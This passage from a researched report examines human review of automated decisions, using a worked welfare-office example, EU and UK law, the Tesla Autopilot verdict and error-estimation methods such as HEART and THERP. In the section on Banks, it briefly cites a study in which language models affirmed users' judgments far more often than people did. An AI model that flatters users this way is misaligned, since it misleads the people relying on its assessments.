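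Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives the person the most influence and makes more intermediate steps visible. They concede that involved interaction also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused an error, and they call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. The argument is plausible, but their mathematics doesn't prove it, and they did not measure whether involved interaction reduces errors.

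The classification also leaves out important practical differences. Twenty yes-or-no questions can count as equivalent to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (more than a million) options, although, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, a person can manage only the questions. Their scheme also does not distinguish between a machine asking for human input and a person stepping in uninvited. The welfare office could therefore switch from approving each refusal to objecting within a day without changing category.

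### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that some overseers will be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can reasonably trust a government when its institutions don't rely on officials being trustworthy. The six principles he proposes, mainly for public bodies, are to justify their oversight, rotate outside auditors, have groups make decisions, limit each institution's powers, let people appeal and hold overseers to account, and publish how the oversight works.

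The principles can conflict. Rotation makes auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them, but it also leaves them with less experience. Laux expects all the applicable principles to improve incentives, but is less sure that they improve competence.

He argues that two people almost never judge better by combining their views, and that a third would help. Whether this holds in the welfare office depends on the voting rule. Suppose several caseworkers review every claim and make their mistakes independently, each with the same 60% catch rate and 4% false override rate as before.

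| Rule for overriding the software | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides | 200 | 380 | 580 |
| Either of two can override | 80 | 745 | 825 |
| Both of two must agree | 320 | 15 | 335 |
| Two of three must agree | 176 | 44 | 220 |

Two caseworkers who must agree do better than the software alone, so Laux is too pessimistic about pairs in this case, though adding a third caseworker does help. The table overstates how well groups do, because caseworkers who read the same file under the same recommendation will often make the same mistake. Three caseworkers also cost three times as much as one.

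Under Laux's principles, the claimant can appeal once the office has refused the claim, but needs reasons and information about the oversight to do so effectively. Banks involves affected people earlier, arguing that professionals develop the expertise they need for oversight through their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. On this view, oversight includes a claimant's phone call about wages that her employer reported twice.

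Banks also warns that AI that seems certain may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did. This is weak evidence about a welfare office, where the software recommends a decision instead of affirming the user's judgment. Her essay doesn't test whether closer relationships reduce errors, but it identifies a source of information that accounts focused on a single overseer tend to leave out.

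The accounts compare as follows:

| Account | What it demands | What affected people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | One person with power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions | Nothing specific; the overseer considers their interests |
| Gaube and colleagues | Assigned staff in several layers who can monitor and intervene | Report problems, or oversee the system if they also use it |
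| Crootof and colleagues | A clear role for the person | Receive reasons or raise objections, if the role provides for it |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Human input that can change the result, preferably at several points | Nothing specific; the person in the loop protects their rights |
| Laux | Institutions that guard against incompetence and bad incentives | Appeal, and use published information |
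| Banks | Good relationships around the system | Take part in those relationships |

### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse. According to the paper, most research suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, so policies that rely on this protection create a false sense of security. That makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and reduces the accountability of vendors and policymakers.

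Crootof and colleagues describe a case that fits this worry. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but an error rate of nearly half is indefensible either way. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

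Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and support its proposed form of oversight with evidence. If no such evidence exists, the agency would have to run experiments with people and the algorithm working together. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with the public's approval. This would give affected people a say before the system could harm them.

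The first step of Green's argument is too strong as a general claim. Workers on the Allegheny County child welfare hotline followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone in cases where people alone outperformed the AI. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and warn against dismissing oversight altogether. But the demand for proof still stands, because if review sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, an office can't assume that review by its own caseworkers helps.

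Supporters of layered oversight can reply that individual mistakes are no great objection, because no single reviewer has to be reliable. If the caseworker misses an error, the analyst may find the pattern, and a compliance officer can stop the system. Air traffic control is the best example in the work of Gaube and colleagues. Controllers, supervisors, engineers and regulators all watch the system, and changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they go into service. Many organisations also have a basic backup that lets every aircraft land.

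A welfare office gets much poorer feedback. Suppose again that its software wrongly refuses 2% of claimants with steady wages and 6% of those with irregular wages. Each month, an analyst carefully checks 100 claims from each group, which takes about 33 hours. The analyst would expect two wrong refusals in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the analyst needs about 370 claims from each group, or nearly four months of checks. If half the software's errors are refusals, it wrongly refuses about 250 claims a month during that time, and the caseworker catches only some of them.

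The analyst has done the job properly, but the office learned about the problem only after it had harmed claimants. It could have run the same check on old claims before launching the software, with caseworkers reviewing the recommendations at their normal speed. That would largely meet Green's demand, provided that someone had the authority to cancel the launch. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Laux described human oversight as concerning systems already in use. Under that definition, the check before launch isn't oversight, so more layers of oversight can't replace it.

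The template can help an office write down what it has to prove, but filling it in does not prove any of it. Members of the group that developed the template completed the four examples themselves and did not measure whether the arrangements reduced harm.

Laux raises a more difficult problem for Green, which is that an experiment needs an agreed standard of success. Such a standard is easy to find for deaths and injuries but not for fairness, and a report full of figures may make the results look more certain than they are. An office can publish its results under several standards, though someone still has to decide which result is acceptable. The office should also test its current practice, because caseworkers without software refuse valid claims too. If it tests only the new system, it may keep the old one because nobody has measured its errors.

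### A definition without the idealised operator

A definition of effective oversight doesn't need to assume an ideal operator if it describes the people who will actually do the work. Oversight meant to reduce harm would then be effective if these people, with the time, information and authority they have on an ordinary day, leave everyone affected with less harm than the system would cause without them. An attentive caseworker with only a minute per claim wouldn't meet this definition just by having an override button.

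Any measure of harm must count the harm overseers cause through needless overrides and delays. It must also count harm to people who are not in the case file, such as the claimant's children, and show how harm is distributed across groups, because a caseworker can reduce the total while making things worse for one neighbourhood. If the office wants the caseworker to give reasons or treat claimants with respect, it should state this as a separate aim and ask claimants whether it is being met.

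Affected people also need a way to tell overseers what the system has got wrong, preferably before the decision takes effect. Otherwise, overseers have to find errors without facts that only the affected people know.

Effective oversight alone doesn't make the software worth using. A good reviewer might halve a terrible system's errors and still leave claimants worse off than before the office bought the system. The office therefore has to compare the reviewed system with both the software alone and its previous practice, and decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the software. If the reviewer adds more harm than they remove, the office can change the reviewer's job or stop counting the reviewer as a safeguard. If it chooses the second option, it has to justify using the software based on how the software performs without review.

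## What does the law require of the human reviewer, and who is liable when review fails?

European and British rules on automated decisions mostly bind the organisation rather than the reviewer. The organisation must provide competent reviewers with real authority, but the rules don't specify what share of errors they must catch. A regulator or court may require an organisation that counts its caseworkers as a safeguard to defend that claim. Once someone has been harmed, liability law matters more, and the reviewer's own conduct can determine who pays.

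### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the welfare office's software counts as AI, it is probably high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits. In that case, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

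The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the office's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell decision subjects that it uses the system on them. It does not have to tell their children or landlords. The Act leaves the office free to organise its own resources. The text sets no minimum time for reading a claim, though "support" arguably includes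 enough time to do so.

The law requires a second reviewer only for software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block a false match. As with two caseworkers who can each override the software, this catches more errors but also rejects more correct matches. That tradeoff is reasonable if a false match could lead to an arrest. But EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities, whose mistakes may be the most serious.

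None of these duties applies yet. The postponement that the Commission proposed in 2025 became law in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744:

| System | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
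| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A welfare office that installed its software in 2026 could therefore wait until August 2030, and a bank that never significantly changes an old credit-scoring system might never have to comply. The Commission may also limit the oversight requirements for some products where other EU law protects people equally well. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or, since the amendment, to machinery.

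The amendment also softened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Organisations used to have to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 will still require people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but until it applies, the weaker duty is the Act's only requirement concerning their competence.

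### Why awareness of automation bias may achieve little

Laux and Ruschemeier see a serious risk that software companies will try to meet the automation-bias requirement by putting a warning on the login screen. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works can't know whether the oversight is effective. No court has confirmed this reading of the Act.

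Even a good warning about automation bias leaves most of its causes in place. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment. Article 14 nevertheless mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier would read a matching duty into Article 26, requiring deployers to address the causes they control. Otherwise, the provider could warn the caseworker about automation bias while the office still allowed less than a minute per claim.

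The requirement could also lead overseers to reject more correct outputs, because a provider that worries only about automation bias has a reason to make its system express more doubt than the evidence justifies. Decision subjects would bear part of the harm. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring a person's mistake to a machine's. That preference is defensible if the mistake delays a decision, but much less so if a caseworker refuses a valid claim that the software would have paid.

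Enforcement is harder still, because a single wrong decision cannot show that the reviewer deferred to the machine. An attentive person might have made the same mistake. Regulators would need to examine many decisions, and re-running them as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. The welfare office's records would show an average of 58 seconds per claim, when a proper check takes ten minutes. That would be strong evidence of poor working conditions, even if nobody could prove what the caseworker was thinking. But unless other law or the system's purpose requires longer, deployers have to keep the system's logs for only six months, and a claimant may take longer than that to discover a mistake.

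People may not even agree on which decisions were unfair. In one example, a provider states that its hiring software will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This breaches the provider's standard, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A court would instead apply discrimination law, which has no such fixed threshold. If the provider, the employer and the court each judged fairness differently, it would be difficult to prove that automation bias had led the overseer to miss an unfair result.

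Some systems on the high-risk list could avoid the requirement if their provider declares that they pose no significant risk. A provider might declare this, for instance, because a system only compares a finished human assessment with past patterns and isn't meant to replace or influence it without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system anyway, and that no authority has to approve the declaration beforehand. Listed systems that profile individuals can't use this exception because they always count as high-risk.

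Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with the evidence. This would clearly improve on a permanent warning, although the research on what reduces these errors is unsettled.

### When a person's involvement is enough to escape Article 22

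Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The restriction doesn't apply if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision, so organisations have a strong incentive to add a reviewer, even one who changes nothing.

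In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, routinely applying an automated result without any actual influence on the outcome doesn't count as human involvement.

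In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan if the score was too low.

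The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a score can be an automated decision even if the person at the bank has both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

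The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. Agreement rates can't show how strong it is, since even a perfect caseworker would agree with accurate software almost every time.

A better measure would be how often caseworkers' decisions change when the recommendation changes but the file doesn't. The office could give caseworkers some old files with the recommendations reversed. A perfect caseworker would reach the same decisions as before, while one who simply followed the recommendations would reverse every decision. This test would show the recommendations' influence directly, but no European court has required it.

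In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal would keep the three permitted grounds but clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Companies could then more easily automate contract decisions openly, without a nominal human reviewer. The AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026 did not change the GDPR.

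### The Dutch and British tests

In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published criteria for meaningful human intervention. They cover the person, the technology, the process and how the organisation governs all three, so they address the causes of failed review more directly than the text of Article 22 does. A reviewer may have the authority to change a result but not enough time to reach a different one, or the screen may make one answer much easier to give. Under the Dutch approach, an organisation has to consider these conditions together. The criteria help interpret the law but don't replace it, so a court could take a different view.

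The UK GDPR's new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026.

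British organisations can now make most significant decisions entirely by software if they provide safeguards, including information about the decision and a chance to obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims involve. Because openly automated decisions are now easier to make lawfully, organisations have less reason to employ a reviewer who simply approves the software's output. They still have an incentive to do so, because an organisation that calls its reviewer's involvement meaningful can avoid the safeguards.

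| Rule | What the reviewer needs | What evidence of influence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias | None specified, though oversight must be effective |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | None specified |
| GDPR, Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Authority, competence and all the relevant data | Some actual influence on the result |
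| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | More than the power to decide otherwise | That the decision does not draw strongly on the automated result |
| Dutch criteria | Suitable working conditions as well as knowledge and authority | That the whole arrangement allows meaningful intervention |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | No fixed measure; the role of profiling must be considered |

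Articles 14 and 26 come closest to describing the idealised operator, because they list the qualities of a good overseer without saying how to check for them. The SCHUFA test depends more on how the decision is made than on the reviewer's qualities. None of the tests requires the reviewer to improve decisions. The caseworker who raises the monthly errors from 500 to 580 has plenty of influence on the result, so the office might satisfy a test of influence while making more mistakes than its software would alone.

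### The moral crumple zone

The law on automated decisions leaves open who should pay or take the blame when a reviewer fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technological system and the company behind it. She called the operator in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

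One of Elish's cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators made serious mistakes while relying on this and other confusing signals, and early accounts blamed them for the accident. Elish also discussed Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Years of automated flight had given the pilots little practice in handling such a situation, and they mishandled it.

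Prosecutors distributed blame in a similar way after the Tempe crash, when they charged the safety driver but not Uber.

The idea is easy to take too far. A person with limited control over a system can still behave recklessly, so being the last human in the chain does not prove innocence. Elish's cases are most useful for asking what the operator could have known and done, and who created those conditions. A Florida jury had to answer both questions about a driver who had admitted fault.

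### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo. They had never used Autopilot, agreed to its terms or seen its warnings.

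The case against McGee was strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he knew that watching for stop signs was his job, and he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. He had pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and the car had warned him that its cruise control would not brake. The parties agreed that in the last five seconds he had been in a better position than Tesla to prevent the crash.

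But the car had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, and had neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a message on the display, which the driver was unlikely to see because his head was down. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake.

Tesla also had evidence that McGee was a poor overseer. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot after repeated warnings about inattention. He could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive, and often did. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's system recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. American road-safety regulators later found that Autopilot's controls did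 not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its capabilities made it easy to trust.

The judge let a jury consider two main alleged design defects, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains. Drivers could turn Autopilot on where Tesla had told them in its manual not to use it, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The system also arguably did too little to ensure that drivers were watching the road. Both defects concern the conditions under which drivers oversee the system, and Tesla, unlike a bystander, could change those conditions.

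Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the judge found McGee's admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Causation was still in dispute. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

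In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages came to $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate of Benavides Leon, and the jury added punitive damages of $200 million (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had settled separately. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict is not yet a settled precedent.

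Tesla has powerful supporters in its appeal. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to a legal duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

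The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the 33% the jury assigned to Tesla is its share of the fault for one crash, and punitive damages depend instead on how badly the company behaved. A manufacturer could bear a minority share of the fault for every accident and still have knowingly left thousands of drivers with a dangerous design. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law is a separate question, and the appeal court may well disagree with the jury about it.

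McGee, the driver, chose to use Autopilot and look away from the road, though he could have driven the car himself. A caseworker who misses a wrong refusal among 10,000 claims a month has no comparable choice. If a jury could hold a company partly responsible for McGee's inattention, the argument for holding an employer responsible for the caseworker's mistake is stronger.

### Injured people who never used the product

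The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Any individual who suffers a type of damage the Directive covers can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product.

Under the Directive, a court assessing whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this can include misuse caused by a lack of concentration, and warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. A manufacturer would therefore find it harder to defend a design that works only for a perfectly attentive person. If the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume a defect, although the manufacturer can rebut this.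 Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, an injured patient might be able to rely on this presumption if the product breaches Article 14.

The Directive also differs from Florida law when a third party's carelessness contributes to the damage. In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own share, so the plaintiffs could collect the other 67% of their compensatory damages only from McGee, whether or not he could afford to pay. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. In a similar European case, a bystander who proved that a defect had helped cause the crash could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

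The Directive will be little help to most people in the welfare office's affected-party table. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination in itself. A patient whose tumour a defective program missed might have a claim, but a family wrongly refused benefits would not, unless the refusal caused damage the Directive covers. The GDPR allows compensation for financial and emotional harm, but only if an infringement of the GDPR caused it, and a mistaken refusal is not necessarily an infringement. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims against people or organisations at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

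### Should the reviewer or the organisation be responsible?

There are good reasons to hold reviewers personally responsible. They are often the last people who can prevent harm, and some ignore obvious errors or use their power to discriminate. If only the employer had to pay damages, a reviewer might take less care. Professions such as medicine also rely on individual duties that an employer cannot cancel. A doctor who follows a recommendation knowing that it would injure a patient should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the hospital's software.

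These reasons are strongest where the reviewer had a real choice. In the welfare office, even a severe penalty could achieve little, because one caseworker can properly check only 960 claims a month, and checking them all would take another 1,507 hours. If the office picked the 960 claims at random, they would contain about 48 errors. Even if the caseworker caught every one, about 452 would remain among the claims confirmed unread. The threat of a penalty might also lead the caseworker to resign.

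The office can hire more staff to cover those hours. At a hypothetical €40 an hour, this would cost about €60,000 a month, or €133 for each additional error caught, if the new staff were perfect reviewers. An office that had to pay more than €133 for each error it missed would save money by hiring them. The office could also improve the software or stop using it, which are decisions the caseworker cannot make.

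Liability gives the office this incentive only if people claim compensation. Suppose half of the 452 remaining errors are wrong refusals, and one in ten of those claimants wins compensation. The average award would then have to reach about €2,700 to match the cost of the extra staff, ignoring what the office would save by making fewer wrong payments. Public bodies also pay damages with taxpayers' money, so their managers may worry less about them than a company's owners would. Regulators therefore need the power to order changes even when few victims sue.

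Organisational liability can distort decisions too. If the office pays only for wrong refusals, it may tell caseworkers to approve doubtful claims, whereas managers who are held responsible only for wrong payments will encourage refusals. An office that is liable for both kinds of error has less reason to reduce one by increasing the other, but claimants are much more likely to find out about a refusal than taxpayers are about an overpayment.

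On balance, the organisation should normally compensate the people harmed, and reviewers should answer personally for deliberate wrongdoing or serious carelessness that was within their control. Employers in many legal systems already pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, so making the organisation pay would not require a new principle. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation would help. Before blaming a caseworker, it would have to show that the caseworker had enough time, the right information and the practical freedom to disagree, and that the organisation had acted on any earlier signs that the review was failing, such as the 23 that Tesla had about McGee.

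## How can designers estimate human error before a system is used?

An employer who must show that its reviewers had a fair chance of catching errors has a stronger case if it estimated those errors before the system harmed anyone. Safety engineers have long made such estimates for aircraft, power stations and medical devices. They expect human error and design for it. Some of their methods estimate the probability of an error, while others only help designers find errors they would not have thought of.

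### Use-related risk analysis

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both call for manufacturers to identify who will use a device and where. Manufacturers then divide its use into tasks and list the errors people could foreseeably make in each one and the harm that could follow. Both documents use the term "use error" instead of "user error" because the fault may lie in the design.

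The FDA calls this a use-related risk analysis. It ranks tasks by how severe the harm could be, not by how likely the error is, since manufacturers can rarely know the likelihood in advance. Welfare software is not a medical device, but the method transfers easily:

| Caseworker's task | Foreseeable error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open the claimant's documents | Confirms the refusal from the summary alone | A family entitled to money goes without |
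| Compare wages with the limit | Reads a monthly wage as a weekly one | Wrong refusal |
| Override the recommendation | Gives up because the override form is too long | A refusal goes out that the caseworker knows is wrong |
| Move to the next claim | Records the decision on the wrong file | Two claimants get wrong decisions |

After improving the design, the manufacturer tests it with representative users. The FDA recommends at least 15 from each distinct group, working without help in realistic conditions. Observers note the errors and then ask the participants what led to them. The welfare office would need ordinary caseworkers working at their usual speed, rather than members of the project team.

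A test with fifteen participants will reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. If each participant has a 40% chance of making an error, it is almost certain to appear at least once. If the chance is 5%, nearly half of such tests would miss it. A short test also can't show how people change with experience. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that people who review nuclear safety documents with AI may get used to it over months or years, until they assume that nothing is wrong when the AI doesn't flag a problem.

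### HEART

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error. One of its simpler methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst chooses the closest of nine general task types, each with a nominal error probability, and selects the relevant conditions from a list of 38 that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies.

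Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the tables and the formula. For one condition, it is

error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

Each further condition adds another bracket to the multiplication.

The caseworker's check resembles a "fairly simple task performed rapidly or given scant attention", which has a nominal probability of 0.09. A shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors has a maximum multiplier of 11. If the analyst judges that 35% of this effect applies, the result is

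0.09 × [(11 − 1) × 0.35 + 1] = 0.09 × 4.5 ≈ 0.41

The caseworker would then miss about 41% of the wrong recommendations, or 203 out of 500. This is close to the 40% assumed in earlier examples, but it doesn't confirm that assumption, because the 35% is a judgment. The caseworker has less than a minute for a check that takes ten minutes, so another analyst could reasonably apply the full effect and predict that the caseworker will miss 99%.

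Aghaei and colleagues also see this proportion as HEART's weak point. They propose asking experts how sure they are and weighting their judgments accordingly. This may combine opinions better, but confident experts can still be wrong.

The choice of task type matters even more. These are the results for four types, all with the time shortage at 35%:

| Task type | Nominal probability | Estimated miss rate | Errors missed out of 500 |
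|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 | 72% | 360 |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 41% | 203 |
| Routine, well practised and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 | 9% | 45 |
| Responding to a system's commands with the help of accurate automation | 0.00002 | 0.009% | Fewer than 1 |

The last type applies only when the automation interprets the situation accurately. It does not fit a caseworker who uses decision software, though it may seem to, because the caseworker is there for the cases the software misinterprets. A supplier who chose this row could report a nearly perfect reviewer by assuming that the software makes no mistakes.

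HEART also has no separate figure for needless overrides. If the analyst applied the 41% to correct recommendations too, the caseworker would wrongly override about 3,850 of them a month, which is implausible for someone who barely has time to confirm them. Needless overrides require their own estimate, and time pressure might even make them rarer.

Some evidence supports the multipliers. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data that met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including time pressure with its factor of 11, revised six and added two, one of which was distraction. But they kept a condition if they found nothing new to contradict it, which is a weaker test than requiring evidence to support it. Williams had invented the method, and his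 company paid for part of the work.

*Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to drug labels, reports that HEART and two similar methods had an average precision of 72% in an earlier validation. Such validations usually count an estimate as precise if it is within a factor of ten of the true value. For the caseworker, that would allow any miss rate from 4% to 100%.

HEART is more useful for comparing designs. If the office hired enough caseworkers to reduce the effect of the time shortage from 35% to 10%, the bracket in the formula would fall from 4.5 to 2. The estimated miss rate would then fall by more than half, whichever task type and nominal probability the analyst had chosen, though the size of the fall would still depend on the multiplier for time pressure.

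### THERP and the second reviewer

The office might instead ask a second caseworker to check every claim. In the earlier example, two caseworkers each missed 40% of the 500 errors, but they both missed the same error only 80 times because they made their mistakes independently. In practice, they might well miss the same errors.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, includes a correction for this. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the method for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two actions, partly by how close together they are in time and place. If the second person normally fails at a rate k, then under high dependence the rate after the first person has failed is

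(1 + k) / 2

This is halfway between the normal rate and certain failure. With k at 40%, the second caseworker misses 70% of the errors that the first missed, so both miss 28% of all errors, or 140 out of 500.

| Dependence | Formula | Second caseworker's miss rate after the first has missed | Errors both miss out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 40% | 80 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 43% | 86 |
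| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 49% | 97 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 70% | 140 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 |

Dependence also weakens the earlier arrangement in which two caseworkers must agree before overriding the software. If they are independent, 335 errors remain in total, counting needless overrides. Under high dependence, about 458 remain, not much better than the 500 that the software makes alone. If either caseworker can override the software, high dependence lowers the total from 825 to about 702, because the two make many of the same needless overrides. The office would still have fewer errors using the software alone.

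High dependence seems plausible here, since both caseworkers see the same recommendation on the same screen and have had the same training. In a paper listed on UCLA's *American Nuclear Society 19th International Conference on Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Analysis* (2025), Cheng and Mosleh note that dependence often comes from such shared features of the organisation or design, which researchers have explored too little. A newer model from the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, considers how one person's failure changes the situation for the next. In the office, the second caseworker might open a file that a trusted colleague has already approved. (Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that automation had failed to flag.)

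### System-theoretic process analysis

A caseworker can also make a mistake when she is attentive and has enough time. Suppose the screen shows a green tick next to a claimant's payslips. The designer meant it to show that the office had received them, but the caseworker thinks the software has checked them. She confirms a wrong refusal because she believes the wages have already been compared with the limit.

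System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed to find mistakes like this. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. The software, the caseworker and the office manager would all be controllers.

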